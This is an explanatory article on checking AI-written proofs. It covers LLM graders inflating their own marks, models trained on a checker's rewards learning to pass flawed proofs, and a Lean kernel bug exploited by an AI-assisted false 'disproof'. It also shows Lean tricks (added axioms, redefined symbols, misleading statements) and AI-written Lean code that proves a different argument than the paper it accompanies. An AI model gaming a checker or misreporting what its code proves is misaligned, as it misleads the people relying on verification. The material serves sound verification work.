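| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

In the worst case of inflation, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, about 22 times the 0.9 that the human graders gave them. It also gave its highest mark to QwQ, which the human graders placed near the bottom, so subtracting a fixed amount from every mark would not make the marks reliable for comparing models.

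The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human ones but were more generous to models from OpenAI, which also made o4-mini. On average it overrated OpenAI's four models by 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8. Petrov and colleagues found the proofs by two of the OpenAI models, o3-mini and o1-pro, unusually clear, so the gap may reflect good presentation rather than simple favouritism, but either way the marks depended on something other than the mathematics.

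These scores are now out of date. Four months after the study first appeared, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini model had earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the contest's own graders marked its proofs. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's US olympiad.

Some graders have improved as well. For the 2026 US olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* compares marks from single models with the final marks after human review. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47.0% after review. GPT-5.4 had also given them 47.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had given its own proofs 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had given them 66.1%. GPT-5.4's match is impressive, but the comparison slightly overstates its accuracy. The reviewers worked from marks that models had already assigned, which may have influenced them, and overrated and underrated proofs can cancel out in a total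 score.

### Planted errors

A harder test, from October 2026, compares marks proof by proof. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad problems and added errors that should reduce the mark by a chosen number of points, such as using a lemma without justification. Two experts graded the resulting 48 flawed solutions.

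Agreement was measured with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 when two graders always give the same mark and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme to consult, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The lower figure is more relevant to research, because a new theorem comes with no marking scheme. The planted errors are also hard to spot because the text around them is sound and well written.

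Asking the same model several times helped little. The table shows how far above or below the experts' marks four models' marks out of 7 were on average, when the models had the solution and marking scheme.

| Grader | One run | Most common mark in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.35 | +1.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 |

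Voting removes occasional slips, but a model that regularly misses a certain kind of flaw will miss it in most of the 16 runs. Ospanov and colleagues also used a setting that makes a model's answers less random, so the runs were already similar.

A more successful method has the model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge repeatedly which defence is fairest. This raised Gemini's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average overmarking from 1.38 points to 0.34, but the method needs a correct solution for comparison.

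Model graders can also be too strict. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge proofs of school and undergraduate problems. When the model disagreed with human graders, it was usually because the model was stricter. It would call a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even if the theorem was true and correctly applied. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a grader's mistakes come from passing bad proofs or failing good ones.

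### Pseudo-formalisation: checking one claim at a time

Lean checks a proof in small steps whose meaning is exact. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to get some of the same benefit without leaving ordinary language. Their method has three main steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, and lists the other modules it relies on. No chain of modules may lead back to its starting point, which rules out circular arguments.
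2. The model checks each module separately. It takes the conclusions of the modules this one relies on as given, and asks only whether the argument gets from the premises to the conclusion.
3. The model goes through the resulting objections and separates real errors from typos and harmless ambiguities.

The modules are short because models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer. Separating them also makes it harder for a claim to change meaning between two parts of a proof. One flawed solution to a 2024 olympiad problem showed that a set of numbers could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. In the rewritten proof, the exact wording of the first claim appeared next to the argument that misused it, and the checker caught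 the error.

This approach doesn't depend on tell-tale phrases, unlike the detector that searched the February answers for words such as "clearly". But a checker can still miss a false premise if it treats that premise as true. The model may also repair a gap without saying so, or introduce a new one, when it rewrites the proof. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have the model compare the two versions and correct any differences.

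For their most demanding test, they used the referees' reports from First Proof's June round. They dropped one system whose proofs had too many errors, and kept only proofs that the referees unanimously considered either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. This left 16 proofs, three correct and 13 flawed, with 24 known errors. GPT-5.5 checked each proof with and without the rewriting.

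| Method | Share of known errors found | Share of objections that matched a known error |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the original proof | 54% | 76% |
| Checking the rewritten modules | 66% | 77% |

Rewriting the proofs helped GPT-5.5 find about three more of the 24 errors without raising more false alarms. Combining several runs on the rewritten proofs increased the share of errors found to 71%, while extra runs on the original proofs found almost no more.

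A single run still missed a third of the errors, and three correct proofs are too few to show how often the method would reject a correct one. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched an error on the list. Most of the proofs came from systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the checker may have been prone to some of the same mistakes as the systems that wrote them.

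Barkallah and colleagues also tested both methods on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs, though the rewriting method again did better.

### Why most accepted proofs can be wrong

The probability that an accepted proof is correct depends on the checker's error rates and on the share of candidate proofs that are correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and that a checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. It accepts 45 correct proofs and 95 incorrect ones, so 45 of the 140 accepted proofs, or about 32%, are correct.

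If 500 of the candidates were right, the same checker would accept 450 right proofs and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted proofs would be right. A checker that does well on a balanced test set can therefore be less reliable on open problems, where most attempts fail. Something like this happened with the Erdős problems, where Aletheia's verifier passed 200 proofs and only 63 were sound.

The checker in the example is still useful. It rejects 860 proofs, and only five of them are right, so a mathematician has 140 proofs to read instead of 1,000. The best way to make its acceptances more trustworthy is to reduce the number of wrong proofs it accepts. If the checker accepted 5% of wrong proofs instead of 10%, about 49% of the accepted proofs would be right. If it accepted every right proof but still accepted 10% of wrong ones, the figure would rise only to 34%.

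Making a grader accept fewer bad proofs usually makes it reject more good ones, as the Ramanujan Challenge showed in the summer of 2026. The contest asked for proofs of ten formulas involving constants such as π. The organisers had proved eight of them but not published the results, and the other two were open conjectures. Entrants sent 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code.

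*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI reviews helped the judges. One model summarised each written proof and listed possible problems. Another did the same for the code, without seeing the written proof, and a further step compared the two reviews. Mathematicians then read the submissions in full, paying special attention to the problems the models had flagged. They judged 54 of the 137 written proofs for the eight main questions to be correct.

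Sorani and colleagues measured how such reviews affected three AI graders, but not how much the reviews helped the mathematicians. With the reviews, wrongly accepted proofs fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts. However, the share of correct proofs that the graders marked down rose from 28.4% to 35.8%, and agreement with the human verdicts fell slightly, from 66.2% to 63.3%. On code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, but a grader that called every piece of code "partial" would also have scored 54.2%.

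Since 83 of the 137 proofs were not correct, these figures mean that the graders accepted about 12% of the bad proofs without reviews and 8% with them. If only one candidate in 20 were correct, as in the example above, about 24% of the accepted proofs would be correct without reviews and 29% with them. These estimates may overstate the graders' accuracy, because usually only one person judged each part of a submission, after seeing AI reviews of it, so the human verdicts were not fully independent of AI judgement.

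### When several models agree

A second checker can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it also accepts 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Of the 45 right and 95 wrong proofs that passed the first check, it would accept about 41 right and 10 wrong, so about 81% of the proofs that passed both checks would be right.

But if the second checker had exactly the same weaknesses as the first, it would accept the same 140 proofs, and their agreement would add nothing. In an intermediate case, where the second checker accepts half of the wrong proofs that the first accepted, only about 46% of the proofs that passed both would be right. The second checker would still accept 10% of wrong proofs overall, but many of them would be ones the first had also accepted.

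Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways, so some of their errors are likely to be related. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, Nvidia's entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote, checked and revised proofs. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in 16 separate judgments, eight from each of two versions.

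The official graders awarded the entry 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system's own verifiers had estimated about 32. After the contest, Moshkov and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the proofs, and this outside jury also gave the entry about 32. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, on which the official graders gave one point each. The error in the total was small, but models from four companies made much the same one, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a "shared blind spot" in model graders.

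The same report includes an audit of 300 proofs of practice problems, with the outside jury's marks as the standard. Nvidia's general-release version rejected 68% of the wrong proofs. A version trained on examples of proofs and gradings was much more selective and accepted only eight wrong proofs. The general-release version rejected two of those eight, so it was a poor second check on that version. A third version, trained by reinforcement learning, rejected six of the eight, so the contest system used it together with the version trained on examples.

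Even this pair accepted one proof that the jury marked 0. The proof relied on a symmetry that did not hold, and a counterexample refuted its answer. It had received full marks in all 24 judgments, eight from each version. If each judgment had been an independent coin toss, the chance of 24 passes would have been about one in 17 million. The pair was also so strict that it rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct. Because the jury consisted of language models, the audit could not count errors that the jury also missed.

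### Selecting and training proofs to pass a checker

Many systems write proofs until one passes the checker, which raises the chance of accepting a wrong proof. Suppose a problem is too hard for a system, so every attempt is wrong, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. More computing power allows more attempts, so it can lead a system to present a wrong proof as correct when it would otherwise have reported failure.

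Moshkov and colleagues chose strict rules because a wrong acceptance ends their system's search for better attempts, while a wrong rejection only delays it. A rejected proof can still be revised and can still become the final submission. When they lowered the requirement from 16 full marks to 14 in the audit, the share of wrong proofs accepted rose from about 1% to 17%.

Training on a checker's verdicts can cause a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many proofs, receives a reward for those that pass and becomes more likely to write similar ones. A correct proof earns the same reward as one that passed because its gap was hard to notice, so the model can get better at writing both kinds.

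Suppose that training doubles the number of right proofs in the original example from 50 to 100, but also makes the wrong ones more convincing, so that the checker now accepts 30% of them. It then accepts 90 right proofs and 270 wrong ones. The share of all proofs that pass rises from 14% to 36%, which looks like a large improvement, but only 25% of the accepted proofs are right, down from 32%.

In the 2025 olympiad study, one problem asked for all the whole numbers with a certain property. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number had it, but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute the error to training that rewards a single final answer in a box, which suits contests like the AIME but not this problem.

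Training with an AI judge can still improve a model's proofs. Nvidia trained one version of its model on rewards from an AI judge, and as the reward rose, so did that version's marks from a different grader, GPT-5.5. The official olympiad graders gave full marks to four of the system's six proofs, so it had learned more than how to score well with an AI judge. A separate AI grader is a useful check on training, but it may miss the same errors as the judge.

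The most direct check is for experts to grade a random sample of the proofs that the final system accepts. In the example after training, about 25 of 100 accepted proofs sampled would be correct.

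## How to test an AI-written Lean proof

Language models that grade proofs pass some bad ones, and so do human referees. Lean's kernel should never do this, because it checks every step by fixed rules. But in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a complete Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false.

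AI-written Lean code can also mislead in much simpler ways. In November, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about such code on the Xena blog:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Good answers to all four questions establish that the theorem is true. A written proof published with the code may still be wrong, because the code may prove the theorem in a different way. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's code and written proof differ in this way.

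### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It amounts to this:

```
import Mathlib
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It compiles anyway because it contains no proof. Fermat meant positive numbers, and requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

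This misformalisation would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement and the failed attempts would probably expose the mistake. The dangerous misformalisations make a statement easier to prove than the author intended, so a valid proof seems to settle a much harder problem.

A Lean proof can be valid but establish nothing useful if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. For example, it is true that every infinite, strictly decreasing sequence of natural numbers contains a prime, but only because no such sequence exists. A sequence that starts at 10 and keeps falling must run out of natural numbers after at most ten steps. It is equally true that every such sequence contains no primes, and Lean would accept proofs of both claims. The contradiction may not be visible in the theorem itself, because an author can declare inconsistent assumptions earlier in the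 file, as Rute (2025) pointed out on Lean's forum. A good test is to ask for one example that satisfies every assumption. For the repaired version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a = b = c = 1 and n = 3 is such an example.

Lean's conventions for arithmetic can also make a statement too easy to prove. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Dividing by zero gives zero, because a function in Lean has to return some value for every input. Neither convention makes Lean inconsistent. The rule that x × (1/x) = 1, for example, still requires x to be nonzero. But Lean can prove, by taking x = 0, that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, which is false in ordinary mathematics.

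Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used the subtraction rule to build a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A simplified version of the trick looks like this:

```
theorem easy_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n ≥ 6) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
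  ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three, by omega⟩
```

In Lean, (p + q) − n = 0 means only that p + q is at most n, not that p + q = n as in ordinary arithmetic. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every n from 6 upwards. For n = 20, Lean calculates 6 − 20 = 0 and accepts the pair. Karazoupis submitted the misleading statement and its proof to an online checking service, where all six kernel checks correctly accepted them, because the proof is valid for the statement as written. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers in exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them.

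A paper's Lean code may also state a lesser theorem than the paper does. One paper that OpenAI released in October claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more. Buzzard counts about 38 papers in the release whose code does not state the main result.

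A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such problems quickly if the statement uses only definitions from Mathlib. But some statements depend on concepts that Mathlib does not yet define. One example is the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. A proposed Lean version of the statement alone relies on more than 10,000 extra lines of code.

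The same difficulty arises with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is finished. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The theorem lists them all, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Buzzard's example is a formal proof that the company Axiom Math announced in 2026.

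The file that states Axiom's theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 of these lines, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were correct was that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

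That evidence is stronger against some mistakes than others. If a faulty definition had put the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false and could not be proved. But if a definition also covered groups it should not, the list would be too long, and the claim would still be true and might be much easier to prove.

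### Does the code compile?

Checking whether published Lean code compiles can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times as long as Mathlib. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, he first put the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it could not damage other files, because Lean code can run programs while it compiles. The computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he could not give a verdict until the code compiled. It compiled once he had temporary use of a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

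Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a platform called Prove2Me, which mapped which theorems depended on which others. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next and could search plain-language descriptions of earlier results to avoid proving them again.

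According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally suggested priorities. The AI agents followed a published account of Andrew Wiles's argument and proved 29,511 theorems on the way. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false statements early.

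Nobody has to read those 29,511 statements to trust the result. If an agent had misformalised one, the kernel would still have checked that the statement as written was enough to prove the next step. Only the final statement has to match what Fermat meant, and Anthropic used a tool to confirm that it matches the version in Mathlib, which human experts had reviewed. This makes the first question much easier for Fermat's Last Theorem than for the classification of finite simple groups, even though both proofs are very long.

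Some of the bulk is avoidable. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are software-generated boilerplate, and roughly 7% of the rest came from the failed attempts. Hales gives another example, in which pruning cut an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise the same theorem by hand, said that Claude's proof taught us nothing about mathematics (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). The theorem was already known to be true. The proof's achievement was to show how much existing mathematics an AI system can formalise.

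A proof that fails to compile is not always wrong, since new versions of Lean can break old code. *The Footprint Moved*, published by Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, applied Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest version, and the repairs left every statement unchanged. Authors can avoid this problem by recording which version they used.

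### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem. The editor shows two blue check marks next to a theorem when Lean's kernel has accepted its proof, even if that proof relies on an earlier theorem whose proof uses `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.

Lean's check marks can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them beside a few lines of nonsense. The code exploited a fault in Lean's function for extracting part of a text, which lies outside the kernel's logic. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

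An author can also add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean takes as given. The false proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime relied on "a standard argument". Someone could simply assume that argument by adding these lines to the file that defines AlwaysPrime:

```
axiom standard_argument : AlwaysPrime
theorem claim : AlwaysPrime := standard_argument
#print axioms claim
```

Lean accepts the theorem because it follows directly from the axiom. The last line exposes this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, including those it uses through other theorems. The list for an ordinary proof contains at most three names, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard parts of Lean's logic. For this theorem, the list would also contain `standard_argument`. If a proof relies on `sorry` anywhere, the list includes `sorryAx`.

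An author might reasonably add an axiom to stand for a published theorem that is too hard to formalise, and the result would then depend on that theorem being true. Rute would not rule this out, but thinks every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A false axiom such as AlwaysPrime is much worse than a doubtful one, because anyone who assumes it can prove any statement.

Other tricks leave no trace in the list of axioms. A Lean file can define new tactics or run other code during compilation, and this code can add a theorem without sending its proof to the kernel. A file can also change what familiar symbols mean. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign to mean multiplication, then proved a theorem that Lean would display only as "1 + 0 = 0". The proof is correct, since the theorem actually states that 1 × 0 = 0, and it passed all the standard checks of the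 time.

Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as "malicious" ones. This is a precaution and doesn't assume that an AI system wants to cheat. For such proofs the manual recommends always using a tool called Comparator, which works as follows:

1. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate "challenge" file and lists the axioms that a proof may use.
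2. Comparator compiles the submitted code in a sandbox.
3. It exports the finished proof terms to a file, leaving behind the programs that produced them.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem matches the challenge and uses only the permitted axioms, and sends the proof through Lean's kernel again. It can also send the proof to a kernel that other people wrote independently.

Comparator would reject the proof that 1 + 0 = 0 because the plus sign in the challenge file still means addition. It would also detect extra assumptions added to the theorem. But it cannot check whether the challenge file states what the mathematician meant, which is why Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture passed.

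A similar tool, SafeVerify, compares a compiled file containing the intended statement with one containing the proof. According to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, users should compile the proof in a sandbox first, because the tool does not guard against code that alters files during compilation. In a forum discussion, Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025) added that SafeVerify does not check files that the proof imports, a serious limitation for AI-written proofs, which may span thousands of files. They also warned that such tools can be too strict, since Lean can interpret the same text slightly differently in two files.

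The table shows how much each check adds to the one above it.

| Check | Problem it can expose | Problem it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | An unfinished proof of this theorem | `sorry` in an earlier theorem |
| List of axioms | `sorry` anywhere, added axioms | A theorem added without a kernel check |
| Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel | A theorem added without a kernel check | Redefined symbols, forged compiled files |
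| Comparator | Redefined symbols, forged compiled files | A bug in Lean's kernel |
| Comparator with an independent kernel | A bug in only one of the kernels | A bug in each kernel, a wrong challenge file |

### How the kernel accepted a false proof

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Kumar published a "disproof" written with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and an independent kernel called nanoda accepted it.

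In Lean, a proposition is a *type*, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. The kernel checks a proof by checking that every expression in it has the right type. Lean can accept an unchecked expression as a proof of something it does not prove.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the bug to *inductive types*, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build one. For example, a tree could be either a leaf or a branch that holds a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested* because trees occur inside another type, list. The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type to represent "list of trees".

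The type of lists has a parameter that specifies what a list contains, such as numbers or trees. A *phantom parameter* is a parameter that plays no part in how a type's objects are built. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, and it never checked the expressions the author had supplied for them. An author could put an invalid expression there and make the kernel accept a proof of "False", which has no valid proof. Every proposition follows from False, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

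The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code does check these expressions and would have rejected Kumar's. Exploiting the bug required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to catch bad definitions by itself.

Three days after Kumar's announcement, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the bug could let through a proof of any theorem, even with Comparator. Replaying the proof did not help if the replaying kernel had the same bug.

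Nanoda should have caught the false disproof, because it checks the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version that had an unrelated bug. The disproof was built to exploit both bugs, using an invalid expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that this version of nanoda accepted. Nanoda's maintainers had already fixed its bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

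The post-mortem identifies only one published proof, Kumar's disproof, as invalid because of the bug. An ordinary formalisation was unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, since the normal route into Lean blocks the invalid expressions. Breitner, writing in December, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone explicitly asked it to.

The Fermat proof is the large result closest in time to the fix. Claude began it ten days later, and nanoda also accepted the finished proof. Lean's developers fixed more kernel bugs on 21 August, four days after Claude finished, and nanoda had also missed one of these. I know of no reason to think the Fermat proof uses any of these bugs, and rechecking it with the repaired kernels would settle the question.

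### More bugs and better kernels

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found with AI that summer. Patrick Hulin had found another a few days earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) notes that that bug did not affect Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to search for more.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Selsam reported. To save time, the kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal. If it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it also treated a and c as equal. This is sound in mathematics, but the kernel's equality test does not recognise every true equality, and could fail to recognise that a equals c when checking them directly. The result therefore depended on what the kernel had checked before. An OpenAI agent found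 two ways to use this inconsistency to prove False, both of which Nanoda rejected.

These bugs reopened an old argument about how to build a proof assistant. Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the rival system Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel has to do too much. In Isabelle, a theorem is a protected object that only a small set of trusted rules can create, so the system does not need to store complete proofs. Lean stores them partly so that other kernels can recheck them. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argued that storing proofs is a constant burden and that the backup it provides can fail when it is needed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel.

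De Moura's post-mortem, which came two days after Paulson wrote this, weakens the objection. After the Collatz bug, Selsam found several other programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These were deliberate tests rather than false proofs published in earnest, so Paulson's observation about past practice may still hold. But they show that a second kernel can catch real faults in the first. As with language models that grade proofs, a second checker helps less the more weaknesses it shares with the first. Lean4lean, for example, shared the fault it had copied from Lean's kernel.

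A more direct remedy is to prove that a kernel can't accept a false proof. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote such a kernel, con-leche, and a Lean proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False unless that set theory is inconsistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

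The proof is about con-leche's program, so it doesn't cover faults in the compiler, the software that translates the program into computer instructions. Breitner therefore used AI to write a second version, con-ron, in the programming language Rust, and proved that it follows the same checking method. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's as well. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now includes con-leche and con-ron, together with nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` checks a project with all four and with Lean's official kernel.

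Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds, but AI-written proofs are growing faster than the tools can handle. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of more than a billion. According to de Moura, the current way of exporting proofs to other kernels does not scale to projects of that size, and his team is working on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

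## The Navier–Stokes proof: does the Lean code match the written argument?

OpenAI released a paper and Lean code on 8 September 2026, when it announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, has 166 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, which most mathematicians would rather read than code. The Lean code, which took GPT-6 Astra a further 17 hours, proves the theorem in a form that Lean's kernels can check. In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found places where the code proves a different bound from the paper or takes a different route. They accept that the theorem is true, but deny that the Lean check is a reason to trust the paper.

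### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. Proving any one of the four statements in the official problem description, labelled A to D, would settle it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its system proved C and D, which say that smooth motion can break down under a smooth outside force.

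The fluid in the paper starts at rest, and its speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes ever longer relative to its width. If τ is the time remaining, the top speed grows slightly faster than 1/√τ, while the volume of the vortex's core shrinks roughly like τ√τ. Kinetic energy is proportional to the speed squared times the volume, so the energy of the core shrinks roughly like √τ.

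Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. That objection is about which problem OpenAI solved, so the proof could still be correct.

The description of OpenAI's code, reproduced on codekk's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, says the code formalises the "results presented in" the paper and explains how to check them with Comparator. Some readers took this to mean that Lean had checked the paper itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the code a formalisation "of the argument". Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares OpenAI's 17 hours with an estimated 132,800 hours to formalise the paper's 166 pages. The estimate uses a 2005 rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and supposes that a research page takes 20 times as long.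 The comparison assumes that the code formalises the 166 pages.

### Finding a proof or translating a text

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks, both called autoformalisation. In the first, an AI system starts with a correct Lean statement of a theorem and a written proof. It writes a Lean proof and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Any complete proof counts as a success, provided it contains no `sorry` and no added axioms.

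The second task is to translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and proof keeps its meaning. This is much harder. Success at the first task is no evidence of success at the second, because the procedure never compares the written steps with the Lean ones. If a written step is wrong, the system has to repair it or work around it to finish.

Their simplest example is the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof factors the expression wrongly, as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this gives −1, but the expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factors. Such a proof can look like this:

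```
import Mathlib
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
```

The table sets the two arguments side by side.

| Step | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Factor the expression | (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong | (x + 1)(x − 1)² |
| Show that it is not negative | Both factors are at least 0, which is false when x < 1 | x + 1 is at least 0 by assumption, and a square is never negative |

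The tactic `ring` checks the algebra and would fail on the wrong factors, so a faithful translation of the written proof could not compile. A reader who knew only that the code compiled might still conclude that the written proof was sound.

A system can also replace a correct argument with a different correct one. One example involves symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that stay the same when reflected in their main diagonal. If such a matrix has rows (a, b) and (b, c), the diagonal entries of its square add up to a² + 2b² + c², which cannot be negative. The written proof first changes coordinates so that b becomes zero. Astra's Lean version skipped that step and worked with the squares directly. Both proofs are correct, but Lean did not check the written one.

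### Four derivatives or five

The clearest mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns smooth functions F of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat with period 1 in each variable and have an average of zero. The lemma finds a function φ, also with average zero, that satisfies

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F.

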